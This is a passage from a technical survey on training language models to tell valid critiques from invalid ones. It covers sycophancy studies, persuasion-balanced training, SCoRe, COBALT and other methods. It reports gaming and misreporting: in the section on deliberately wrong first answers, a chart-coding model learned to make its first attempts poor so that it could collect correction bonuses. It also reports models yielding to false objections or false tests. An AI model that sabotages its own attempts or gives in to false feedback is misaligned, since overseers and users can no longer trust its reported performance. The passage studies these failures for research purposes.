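The easiest way to get an invalid critique is to ask a model to argue for a wrong answer. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini pick the most plausible wrong option for each of 2,246 multiple-choice questions. The model then argued for that option by appealing to logic, evidence, experts, authorities, or positive or negative emotion. It also wrote matching appeals for the correct option, to be used when the original answer was wrong.

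This method needs no separate labeling, because whoever requests the appeal knows which option is right. However, the label applies only to the appeal's conclusion. The automatic checks tested whether an appeal supported its option, and an invented statistic can support an option as well as a real one. An appeal for the right answer may therefore have partly invalid content, and an author that learns to accept it may also learn to accept made-up evidence.

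One can also start with a valid critique and damage it. *GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) did this to train critics of scientific papers. It took comments that researchers had accepted from their reviewers and worsened one quality at a time (specificity, clarity, accuracy, focus on what matters or supportive tone). A model then had to identify which quality had been worsened. It was right more than 94% of the time for every quality except specificity, where it was right 62% of the time.

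Damaging critiques in five ways works for teaching a critic to write well, but only damage to accuracy reliably makes a critique false. A vague or rude comment may still be true. An author trained to treat all five kinds of damaged critique as invalid would learn to reject true comments for being badly written.

Natural mistakes in critiques are more realistic than manufactured ones, and people who receive critiques often leave a record of whether they agreed. Mun and colleagues used discussions of about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. GPT-4.1 split the reviews into separate comments and labeled each one valid if the researchers who submitted the paper agreed with it, or invalid if they rebutted it. Human checkers found 93.6% of these labels accurate, but this shows only that GPT-4.1 usually interpreted the replies correctly. The labels can still be wrong about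 the comments themselves, because researchers who want their paper accepted have a reason to concede doubtful points and may also rebut sound ones.

Software developers have less reason to be polite to an automated reviewer. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied developers' responses to 31,073 comments that the tool CodeRabbit had made on proposed code changes. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to further discussion. Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to sort the 17,500 rejections by reason, after checking its labels against their own on a smaller sample.

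Of the rejected comments, 42.0% were valid but went against a deliberate trade-off or a personal preference. One developer, for example, turned down a suggestion to add error handling because the code was only a prototype. Another 14.7% were redundant or out of scope, and their claims may or may not have been true. The remaining 43.3% alleged a problem that didn't exist. A training set that labelled every rejected comment as invalid would therefore mislabel at least 42% of them, and possibly up to 57%. The sample is also selective, because developers had replied to only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments.

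Using a model to judge each critique's content brings other errors. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), model judges approved only 88% of people's comments on student essays. A manual review of the 448 rejected comments found that some were useless, such as "same comment as earlier". But the judges had also rejected short corrections like "comma after to", vague remarks grounded in the student's writing, and comments on contradictions that the judges couldn't see because they saw only an excerpt of the essay.

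A model can learn the wrong lesson from accurate labels if valid and invalid critiques also differ in style. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains critiques that its creators rated by hand. The long critiques that the creators wrote themselves were almost always strong, while model-written critiques were disproportionately weak. A model trained on this data could score well by accepting whatever sounded like a careful human, without checking the arguments.

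The problem is smaller when the same writer produces both the valid and the invalid critiques under similar instructions, as GPT-4o mini did for Tan and colleagues. Pairing the same critique with both a right answer and a wrong one, as in the pens example, removes it.

### What one-sided data teaches

Many methods train the answering model on examples that each contain an answer, a critique and an improved answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, points out that this can teach the model to follow critiques whether or not they are valid, because following the critique is correct in every example.

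A similar problem arises when users in the training data are always right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses examples in which a user correctly states the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. A model trained on these examples also confirms wrong answers.

Recent models can give in to an objection whether or not it is valid, even without such narrow training data. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), models trained for chemistry were told that their answer was wrong, whether or not it was. They abandoned 22% to 32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. These objections reduced accuracy most in models that had undergone preference optimisation.

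Training only on invalid critiques causes the opposite failure, in which models reject valid critiques. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, using 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. The user then suggested the correct answer, adding "I am not sure". The table shows how often each model accepted the correction.

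| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step, no training | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with wrong users | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

Models fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these valid corrections. Models given the step-by-step prompt accepted 60.9% to 75.2%. This is the fairest comparison available, though an ordinary prompt might have given a different baseline. The user's "I am not sure" may also have made the corrections easier to dismiss.

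Like the *Feedback Friction* tests, this one gives a high score to a model that accepts every correction, so it needs to be read together with a test of whether the model resists false claims. When the question contained a false claim, Qwen2.5 with the step-by-step prompt was right only 7.5% of the time. Fine-tuning to disagree raised that to 21.6%, but also led the model to reject valid corrections. SMART, the method Beigi and colleagues propose, reached 50.3% and also accepted valid corrections most often. It searches for lines of reasoning in which each step makes the correct answer more certain, then reinforces them. Its results suggest that a model can learn to resist false claims without becoming less willing to accept true ones.

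### Balanced conversations in FlipFlop

Laban and colleagues tried a balanced training set in 2023. They suspected that models give in to challenges because users who challenge an answer in the training data are usually right. They generated 10,000 conversations in which a user challenged the model's answer. In half, the model corrected a wrong answer, and in the other half it confirmed a right one. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several versions of this data, training it only on the final reply so that its first answers wouldn't get worse.

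| Training data | Average change in accuracy after a challenge |
|---|---|
| None | −9.5 points |
| One task, one challenge | −17.3 |
| One task, 40 challenges | −19.4 |
| Three tasks, 40 challenges | −5.7 |
| Three tasks, 40 challenges, half ordinary instructions | −3.8 |
| The same, restricted to examples chosen using the model's own answers | −6.1 |

A balanced training set wasn't enough by itself. Training on a single task increased the accuracy lost after a challenge, and varying the wording of the challenge didn't help. Training on three tasks roughly halved the loss, and replacing half of the conversations with ordinary instruction data reduced it further, to 3.8 points. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which Laban and colleagues had kept out of training, the best versions still lost 12 to 13 points, compared with 26.5 before training.

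It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from better judgement and how much from a general reluctance to change answers, because Laban and colleagues report the trained models' overall change in accuracy but not the shares of right answers spoiled and wrong answers corrected. Training also cut the share of conversations with an apology from 60.8% to under 2%. A model can learn to stop apologising without learning anything about when it is wrong, and some of the gain in accuracy may be equally superficial.

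The challenges in FlipFlop give no reasons, so the model can judge only its own answer. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes data in which the right response depends on what the feedback says. A model plays a student who has a particular misconception and has already given a wrong answer. In the training examples, the student corrects the answer only when the feedback addresses that misconception. If the feedback is generic or about another mistake, the student keeps the answer, pushes back or expresses confusion.

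Training a model to keep a wrong answer when the critique is invalid makes it behave like a realistic student and makes its revisions depend on the content of the feedback. A model acting as an ordinary author should not learn this, because a wrong answer needs changing even if the critic explains the problem badly.

### Persuasion-Balanced Training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes an early use of preference optimisation to train both behaviours together. Its method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, takes its examples from arguments over trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

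Both models first answer the question on their own, because a model that sees the other's answer tends to copy it. They then take turns replying. Some prompts tell a model that its opponent is wrong and ask it to persuade the opponent through logic, emotion or a show of expertise. Others tell it to defer to the opponent or never to change its answer. Each model writes a separate reply for each prompt, so the conversation branches into a tree. A branch stops when the models agree or after four turns.

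Every reply in the tree gets a score:

score of a reply = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all direct responses to it

Each response's score also counts the responses that follow it, so a reply gets credit for every correct answer it leads to. Suppose two models are asked which planet has the shortest day. Model A correctly says Jupiter, and model B says Saturn. In the third turn, A either keeps its answer or switches to Saturn. If A switches, the models agree and the branch ends. If A keeps Jupiter, B replies in the fourth turn and either keeps Saturn or switches to Jupiter.

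| Turn | Reply | Point for its own answer | Points from responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A keeps Jupiter | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A switches to Saturn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B switches to Jupiter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | B keeps Saturn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two replies to the same message form a preference pair if their answers differ, and training favours the one with the higher score. When model A is right and model B is wrong, A's pair favours resisting a wrong claim and B's favours accepting a right one. A single argument between them can therefore provide both kinds of pair, because each model gives its own answer and critiques the other's.

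This scoring can favour rejecting a valid critique. Suppose A had said Saturn and B Jupiter. If A concedes, its reply scores 1 and the branch ends. If A refuses, its own answer scores 0, but its reply gains a point for every response in which B repeats Jupiter. With one such response the two replies tie, and with two the refusal scores higher, so training on the pair would teach A to refuse. Averaging the responses' scores instead of adding them would avoid favouring longer arguments in this way.

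Pairs that favour resisting outnumbered those that favour accepting, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded the surplus, leaving 3,554 training examples. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies and then applied direct preference optimisation to the pairs. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same number of examples of only one kind.

The test used new trivia arguments produced in the same way. In half of them, the other speaker proposed replacing a correct current answer with a wrong one, and in the other half, a wrong current answer with the correct one. Accuracies below are averages over three runs, and the d′ values are calculated from those averages.

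| Model and training | Accuracy when resisting wrong claims | Accuracy when accepting right claims | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 25.3% | 65.6% | −0.26 |
| Mistral-7B, accept-only | 20.9% | 62.6% | −0.49 |
| Mistral-7B, resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | −0.38 |
| Mistral-7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 0.21 |
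| Llama-3.1-70B, resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | −1.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 1.34 |

When an argument began with a right answer, this calculation counts every wrong final answer as agreement with the critic, even if the author refused to answer or named a third option. When it began with a wrong answer, only a correct final answer counts as accepting the critique. Both choices lower d′, which is why some values are negative. The changes between rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

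After resist-only training, Mistral-7B kept far more right answers but accepted far fewer corrections. Its criterion, which measures bias against revising, rose from about −0.53 to 0.57, so a bias toward revising became a bias of about the same size against it. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes valid critiques from invalid ones, fell slightly. Balanced training also increased the bias against revising, but it raised d′ by 0.57.

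Balanced training produced a more impressive gain for Llama-3.1-70B, raising its d′ by 0.94 and improving both accuracies. The criterion moved only from about −0.09 to 0.18, so a general change in reluctance cannot explain the result. The training arguments also came entirely from much smaller models. The trained model seems to have become better at comparing the plausibility of two answers.

The resist-only 70B model's large drop, with a d′ of −1.08, reflects damage from training more than bad judgement about critiques. The model kept fewer right answers than the untrained model, even though it was trained only to keep them. In some runs it had started refusing to answer questions at all, and its results varied widely from run to run.

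### A repeat on exam and safety questions

Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a similar mixture, a method they called Holistic DPO. GPT-4o mini wrote replies that refuted the invalid appeals and agreed with the valid ones, and training favoured these over the original replies. They compared this method with resist-only training and with prompting the untrained model to be cautious and weigh the evidence. Each test lasted three rounds, with a new appeal for the same option in each.

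| Question set and method | Wrong answers corrected after valid appeals | Right answers lost after invalid appeals | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, untrained | 98.7% | 96.7% | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro, cautious prompt | 98.6% | 94.8% | 0.57 |
| MMLU-Pro, resist-only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.44 |
| MMLU-Pro, balanced | 89.4% | 73.5% | 0.62 |
| SALAD-Bench, untrained | 71.7% | 94.2% | −1.00 |
| SALAD-Bench, cautious prompt | 87.3% | 81.1% | 0.26 |
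| SALAD-Bench, resist-only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.22 |
| SALAD-Bench, balanced | 70.3% | 14.0% | 1.62 |

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, balanced training achieved little. The model lost fewer right answers, but mostly because it became less likely to change any answer. Its d′ was 0.62, barely above the 0.57 that the cautious prompt produced without any training. On SALAD-Bench, where each question has one safe option, d′ rose by more than 2.5.

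The difference may come from how well the author could answer the questions itself. It answered only about 37% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly both before and after training, so it often had little basis for checking an appeal. On SALAD-Bench, training raised its first-answer accuracy from 72% to 89%. It had apparently learned to recognise safe options, so it would not need to weigh the critic's argument. The acceptance rate for valid appeals is also less certain on SALAD-Bench, because the trained model's first answer was wrong on only about 50 questions.

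Adding more data that only taught the model to resist invalid critiques made it steadily harder to mislead but worse at accepting valid ones. With balanced data, its resistance grew more slowly, but its acceptance of valid critiques declined much less. Including both valid and invalid critiques therefore matters more than the amount of data.

The critics in these balanced sets always dispute the current answer, so no example shows a critic approving a wrong one. Laban and colleagues used only challenges, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ended a branch once the models agreed, and Tan and colleagues always argued for a different option. A model trained on these sets therefore gets no practice at finding an error that its critic has missed.

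### How many critiques should be valid

No 2026 study appears to have tested which ratio of valid to invalid critiques is best for training an author. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues came closest by training three versions on the same amount of data, in effect one with only accept examples, one with only resist examples and one with half of each. The even mix was clearly best, but a set with 30% or 70% accept examples might have done better still.

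Research on related questions offers only indirect evidence about what share of training critiques should be invalid. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a model that scores attempts to fix software without running the code. It varies the proportion of successful and failed attempts in a fixed amount of training data, and favours two successes for every failure. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) splits a fixed budget between expert demonstrations and examples in which a model explains what was wrong with its own action.

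The ratio of valid to invalid critiques probably affects the author model's threshold for accepting a critique more than its ability to tell good critiques from bad ones. If half the critiques in training are valid, the model may learn a prior of 50% that any critique is valid. It would then reject too many good critiques from a critic that is right 90% of the time, and accept too many bad ones from a critic that is usually wrong.

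The right ratio of valid to invalid critiques would also change as the author model improved. If a critic objects to every answer, its objections are valid only as often as the answers are wrong. When the author's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, the share of valid objections falls from 30% to 10%. A mixture that suited the author at the start of training would therefore leave it too willing to revise by the end.

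## Rewards for correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

Reinforcement learning keeps the training mixture up to date because the author writes new first answers throughout training. As the author improves, the mixture contains fewer answers that need correcting. Reinforcement learning still needs a reward that favours both correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones. The obvious reward, a point for a correct final answer, can teach the author to leave every answer unchanged.

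SCoRe (Kumar et al., 2024), an influential early attempt to solve this, trains intrinsic self-correction. After every first answer, the model gets the same instruction to correct any error, with a warning that there might be one.

### Why imitating corrections falls short

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They had it answer competition maths problems from the MATH dataset and then revise its answers, and they built two kinds of training set from the results. The STaR set keeps only the conversations in which the model corrected a wrong answer. The Pair-SFT set pairs a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem and presents the second as a revision of the first. They also made a larger version of each set by adding examples in which both answers were right.

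The table gives their results as percentages. The figures for fixed and spoiled answers are percentages of all problems, and the keep and fix rates can be calculated from the other columns.

| Training | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Fixed | Spoiled | Keep rate | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 70.0 | 9.7 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 64.6 | 12.1 |
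| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 95.9 | 5.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 93.1 | 11.3 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Every conversation in the basic STaR set ends with a corrected answer, so the model had no examples of keeping a right one. It changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding right-to-right pairs reduced this from 19.6% to 2.2% of problems, but also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With Pair-SFT, the same addition stopped the model from both spoiling right answers and correcting wrong ones, so its second attempt no longer affected accuracy.

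In this failure, called collapse, the trained model stops making real changes on its second attempt. Kumar and colleagues also measured how much text changed between attempts. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the fine-tuned models often changed nothing. The likely reason is that the model could rarely distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, which made copying much easier to learn than correcting.

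Off-policy data is also a problem for imitation, because a model that practises on old mistakes can get worse at fixing its current ones. Kumar and colleagues call this distribution shift, and their clearest evidence comes from programming. They used Pair-SFT to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on short Python tasks, then had it repair faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2. It repaired 59.8% of them, up from 47.3% before training. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, a different set of tasks, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Before the Pair-SFT training, revising had raised its accuracy by three points.

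### Why plain reinforcement learning also collapses

Reinforcement learning removes most of the distribution shift, but the model can still learn to repeat its first answer instead of correcting it. Kumar and colleagues tried a simple version in which the model answered, revised and earned a point if the second answer was right. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between the two did not grow. In many cases, the model quickly learned to keep its first answer, much as the fine-tuned models had.

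An author can earn full marks on the training problems either by correcting its mistakes or by giving the best first answer it can and repeating it. The reward doesn't distinguish between these, and the model's performance before training favours repeating. The untrained model changed 4.6% of answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong, so it could raise the accuracy of its second answers from 41.4% to 52.6% just by copying its first ones. Once the author mostly copies, it produces few real corrections for training to reinforce. A method called PAG addresses this by having the author judge its answer before deciding whether to revise.

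### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe first breaks the habit of copying and then trains both answers together. Let r1 and r2 be the scores of the first and second answers, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Stage one maximises the average of:

r2 − β₂ × KL(first answer)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and this term applies it only to the first answer. Kumar and colleagues set β₂ to 0.1 for maths, ten times the weight of the ordinary drift penalty that applies in both stages. The author therefore can't gain much by improving its first answer, and has to write a better second one. It doesn't have to look for errors in the first answer to do this, and may solve the problem again instead.

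Stage two lets the first answer improve as well. It maximises the average of:

r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1) − β₁ × [KL(first answer) + KL(second answer)]

The new term, α(r2 − r1), rewards turning a wrong answer into a right one and penalizes the reverse by the same amount. The table shows the total reward before the drift penalties, for α = 2 and for α = 10, the value Kumar and colleagues used.

| First answer | Second answer | No bonus | α = 2 | α = 10 |
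|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, spoiling a right answer earns as much in total as fixing a wrong one.

### Getting the first answer wrong on purpose

When α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a higher total reward than two right answers. An author that already knows the right answer could therefore cheat by giving a wrong one first and then "correcting" it.

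SCoRe avoids rewarding a deliberately wrong first answer by giving each answer credit only for its own immediate reward. The first answer earns r1, and the second earns r2 + α(r2 − r1). A wrong first answer therefore loses a point, and the bonus for correcting it goes entirely to the second answer.

Under this rule, the second answer's reward can be rewritten as (1 + α)r2 − αr1, where r1 is already fixed when the author writes that answer. A right second answer is therefore always worth 1 + α more than a wrong one, whether the author is fixing a mistake or keeping a right answer. Averaged over many samples, the bonus doesn't favour correcting over keeping. At α = 10, it multiplies the second answer's weight by 11 relative to both the first answer and the drift penalty. Extra weight on the second answer seems a more accurate description of the bonus than Kumar and colleagues' description of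 it as a reward for progress.

The results show no sign of deliberate mistakes. First-answer accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, the same as in a version trained without the bonus. On HumanEval it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

Kumar and colleagues also tried passing 80% of the second answer's reward back to the first, with α = 1, and the author still collapsed. At that setting, the first answer gets a credit of 1.8 if both answers are right and 1.6 if it is wrong and the author then corrects it, so the author has no incentive to get the first answer wrong on purpose. It would have one if α were above 1.25, so combining this way of sharing credit with SCoRe's actual α of 10 would be risky.

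Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MM-ReCoder* that the risk is real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Python code that reproduces a chart. After its first attempt, the model sees the chart its code produced, or an error message, and revises the code. One version of the training rewarded the final chart's quality and added 0.1 if that chart was better than the first. Both attempts shared this reward, which gave no separate credit for the first chart's quality.

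The model learned to produce extremely poor first charts. Only 64.5% of its first programs ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus. It then improved 87.5% of its charts, but the average final score was 84.3 out of 100, barely above the 83.9 without the bonus. Nearly all of its apparent skill at correction came from making the first attempt worse. Counting the first chart's quality at half weight stopped the model from doing this, but it then repeated its code unchanged in 55.6% of cases.

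In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues (1999) showed how to add a bonus without encouraging this kind of behaviour. They proved that the best policy stays the same if each step's bonus equals the change in "potential", a number attached to each situation. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that in tasks that end, the final potential has to be zero. The bonuses add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so an ending worth nothing, with a potential of 1,000, could otherwise beat an ending worth 100 with a potential of 10.

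SCoRe's bonus resembles this scheme, with a potential of α whenever the current answer is right. A complete version would also add α for a right first answer and reset the potential to zero at the end, leaving the total reward at r1 + r2. SCoRe does neither, so the totals change. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that even a one-time bonus can change which course of action scores best. SCoRe's bonus was intended to do this, because with a neutral bonus, answering well and then copying that answer would remain as good a strategy as before.

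### Where the 15.6 points came from

Kumar and colleagues reported that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Before this training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second answers. After it, accuracy rose by 4.4 points. Most of the improvement came from keeping right answers. The share of the 500 test problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 points. The share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose from 4.6% to 5.8%, which accounts for the other 1.2.

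The 1.2 points somewhat understate how much better SCoRe became at fixing wrong answers. Its first answers were better, so it had 200 wrong answers to fix instead of 237, and those that remained were probably harder to fix. The share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 9.7% to 14.5%.

Most of the 14.4 points, however, could be gained without training. When Kumar and colleagues tested the untrained model with Self-Refine prompting, it spoiled only 4.2% of problems, which accounts for 11.6 of the 14.4 points. SCoRe's advantage over Self-Refine is 5.4 points, of which 2.8 come from spoiling fewer answers and 2.6 from fixing more. This gain is smaller but more balanced, and a general reluctance to revise can't explain it. d′, calculated from fixed and spoiled answers as before, is about −0.1 for Self-Refine and 0.9 for SCoRe.

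On HumanEval, training increased the benefit of revising from 3.0 to 12.2 points, mainly because the model fixed more wrong programs. Revision corrected a wrong program on 15.2% of problems, up from 7.9%, while the share where it broke a correct program fell only from 4.9% to 3.0%. The untrained model already kept about 91% of its correct programs, so it had less room to improve there.

Kumar and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on MATH.

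| Version | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Trained on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without stage one | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in stage two | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Removing either stage one or the bonus roughly halves the benefit of revising. But these differences are only 9 to 11 problems out of 500, so another training run might give different results. The model trained to give a single answer got 61.8% right on its first attempt. SCoRe's second answer was only 2.6 points better and required about twice as much writing.

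The second answer may still be worth generating. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer among 32 independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 attempts and revising each one raised it by 10.5. SCoRe trains for a single revision, and further revisions raised accuracy only slightly before it levelled off.

### Keeping earlier attempts out of the author's control

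Having the author revise attempts that it can't influence protects more directly against sabotage. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming problems. A reference model makes up to three attempts at each problem, and after each attempt it sees one of the tests it failed. Chen and colleagues store these histories, cut them at different points and train the author to write only the next program. The author writes 16 versions of that program for each history, and GRPO compares them.

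The main reward is 1 for a program that passes every test, 0.2 for one that passes at least half, 0 for one that passes fewer and −0.1 for one that passes none. A badly formatted reply loses 0.9, nearly as much as a correct program earns, while a well-formatted one can gain up to about 0.1. There is also an improvement term:

0.1 × (pass rate of the new program − best pass rate of the earlier programs)

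This term resembles SCoRe's bonus but has even less effect. All 16 versions follow the same history, so they share the same best earlier pass rate, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. This leaves a small reward for passing more tests. The total reward is capped at 1, so the term adds nothing for a correctly formatted program that passes every test, and in practice it mostly ranks failing programs by how many tests they pass.

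Stored histories bring back some of the distribution shift that hurt Pair-SFT, since the mistakes come from another model. But the author model writes its own corrections instead of imitating another's. Chen and colleagues also prove that the loss from this shift is bounded if the author model stays close to the reference model. The bound grows with the number of rounds and with the square root of the permitted KL divergence.

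On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B rose from 29.8% to 34.6% over eight revisions. After COBALT training, it rose from 30.8% to 38.0%. The benefit of revising therefore grew from about five points to seven, and the accuracy of the first program rose by about one point. These results don't isolate the effect of the improvement term, which is probably too small to explain much of the gain.

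Chen and colleagues also tested false feedback, a kind of invalid critique. In 184 problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests so that a correct program would appear to fail. The COBALT-trained Qwen3's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight revisions. Much stronger models also lost accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 82.4% to 78.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68.9% to 51.2%.

Training apparently increased the model's tendency to follow false tests. Chen and colleagues counted 229 cases in which the original Qwen3 changed its program to satisfy a false test, and 855 after fine-tuning and COBALT. Some of the increase may reflect better programming, because the count includes only programs that also pass all the true tests the model could be shown.

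Adding false feedback to the training set largely solved this problem. Chen and colleagues replaced the true test results in some stored histories with false ones, adding 6,894 examples, about a third of the enlarged set. On the problems with false tests, the retrained author's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5%, and the number of obedient changes fell to 85. With true feedback, its final accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.5% on one set of problems and fell from 38.0% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench. It therefore learned to resist false tests while still using true ones about as well as before, at least for errors of the kind it had trained on.

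### Comparing revisions of the same first answer

Tang and colleagues let their chart-drawing model write its own first attempt but changed which attempts they compared. In ordinary two-turn GRPO, the model writes eight pairs of attempts, and training reinforces the pairs with the best final scores. Suppose one pair starts with a chart that scores 0.9 and repeats it, while another starts at 0.5 and improves to 0.7. The first pair ends with the higher score, so training reinforces copying and discourages the improvement.

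Tang and colleagues instead had the model write one first chart and eight revisions of it. If the first chart scores 0.5, a revision that scores 0.7 now does better than an unchanged copy. This stage trains the model only on the revisions. A later stage returns to separate pairs and trains it on both attempts. The table gives improved and degraded charts as shares of the test charts, and scores out of 100.

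| Training | First score | Second score | Improved | Degraded | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Shared first chart | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first chart, then separate pairs | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |

Sharing the first chart clearly reduced copying, and the two stages together gave the highest final score. It is less clear whether the model got good at judging when to revise. It improved about four times as many charts but also made three times as many worse, so much of the change was that it revised more often.

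Tang and colleagues' explanation for the original copying matches what SCoRe's results suggest. Before reinforcement learning, they had fine-tuned the model on 7,000 two-attempt examples in which the second chart was always better. This cut repeated code from 81.5% to 2.3%, but when both programs ran, the second chart was on average 0.54 points worse. By their account, imitation had taught the model to change its charts but not to improve them, so copying was safer than revising once reinforcement learning began.

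The benefit over training a single attempt was again modest. Tang and colleagues' final model, which also learned from another model's ratings of its charts, scored 84.8 after one revision, compared with 84.3 for a version they trained to write just one program. The two-attempt model reached 86.5 after three revisions, which suggests the revision skill had some value beyond the first correction.

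### Credit within a single chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often revise their answers without being told to. They reach an answer partway through a long chain of reasoning, then keep going and sometimes end up with a worse one. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, apply the idea of rewarding good changes to these unprompted revisions. Their method, DASH, searches the reasoning for phrases such as "the answer is", splits the text at each answer it finds and checks those answers against the correct one.

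Suppose a chain of reasoning on the pens problem reaches 180, then 160 and finally 140. Standard GRPO gives every word the same negative credit because the final answer is wrong, so it also discourages the step that found 160. DASH gives positive credit to the stretch from 180 to 160 and negative credit to the stretch from 160 to 140:

credit for a stretch that ends on a right answer = |A| × d

credit for a stretch that ends on a wrong answer = −|A| × w

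Here |A| is the size of the credit that GRPO would have given the whole chain. The factor d starts at 1 and shrinks if the model keeps confirming the same right answer, so that it doesn't learn to check endlessly. The factor w grows from 1 to at most 3 as a bad stretch continues. Separate rules apply to the text before the first answer. DASH also gives partial credit to a chain that found the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one, with more credit if little of the text came after the change.

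Lee and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of difficult maths problems. Adding DASH to GRPO raised the model's average accuracy from 57.0% to 57.5%. Adding it to Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias related to answer length, raised accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%. DASH with GRPO also raised the average accuracy of two larger models, by 1.5 and 4.1 points.

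Lee and colleagues found that the model lost right answers most often on the 2025 AIME competition, so DASH should help most there. Its results were weakest there instead, and adding it to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the credit also wasn't enough by itself. Without the partial credit for lost answers, DASH with GRPO averaged 54.6%, below both plain GRPO and the untrained model's 55.7%. Without the growing penalty, it averaged 55.3%.

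## Reinforcement learning with a critic in the loop

SCoRe gives the author the same instruction after every answer, so the author has to find its own mistakes. A critic that comments on the particular answer can give the author much more information. What the author learns from the critic depends partly on how often the critic is wrong during training. In some methods, the critic has the solution and comments only on wrong answers, so the author can safely assume that any answer that gets a comment is wrong. In others, the author gets feedback from peers that are often wrong, so it has to judge when to accept it.

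### A teacher that knows the solution

RL2F, short for Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback, uses a critic that knows the solution. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, introduced the method at Google DeepMind in February 2026. A training conversation goes like this:

1. The author answers a problem, and a program checks the answer.
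2. If the answer is right, the author earns a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.
3. If it is wrong, a teacher that can see the solution writes a hint. The teacher's instructions forbid it to reveal the answer.
4. The author tries again with the whole conversation in view, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. If the author reaches the turn limit without a right answer, it earns nothing.

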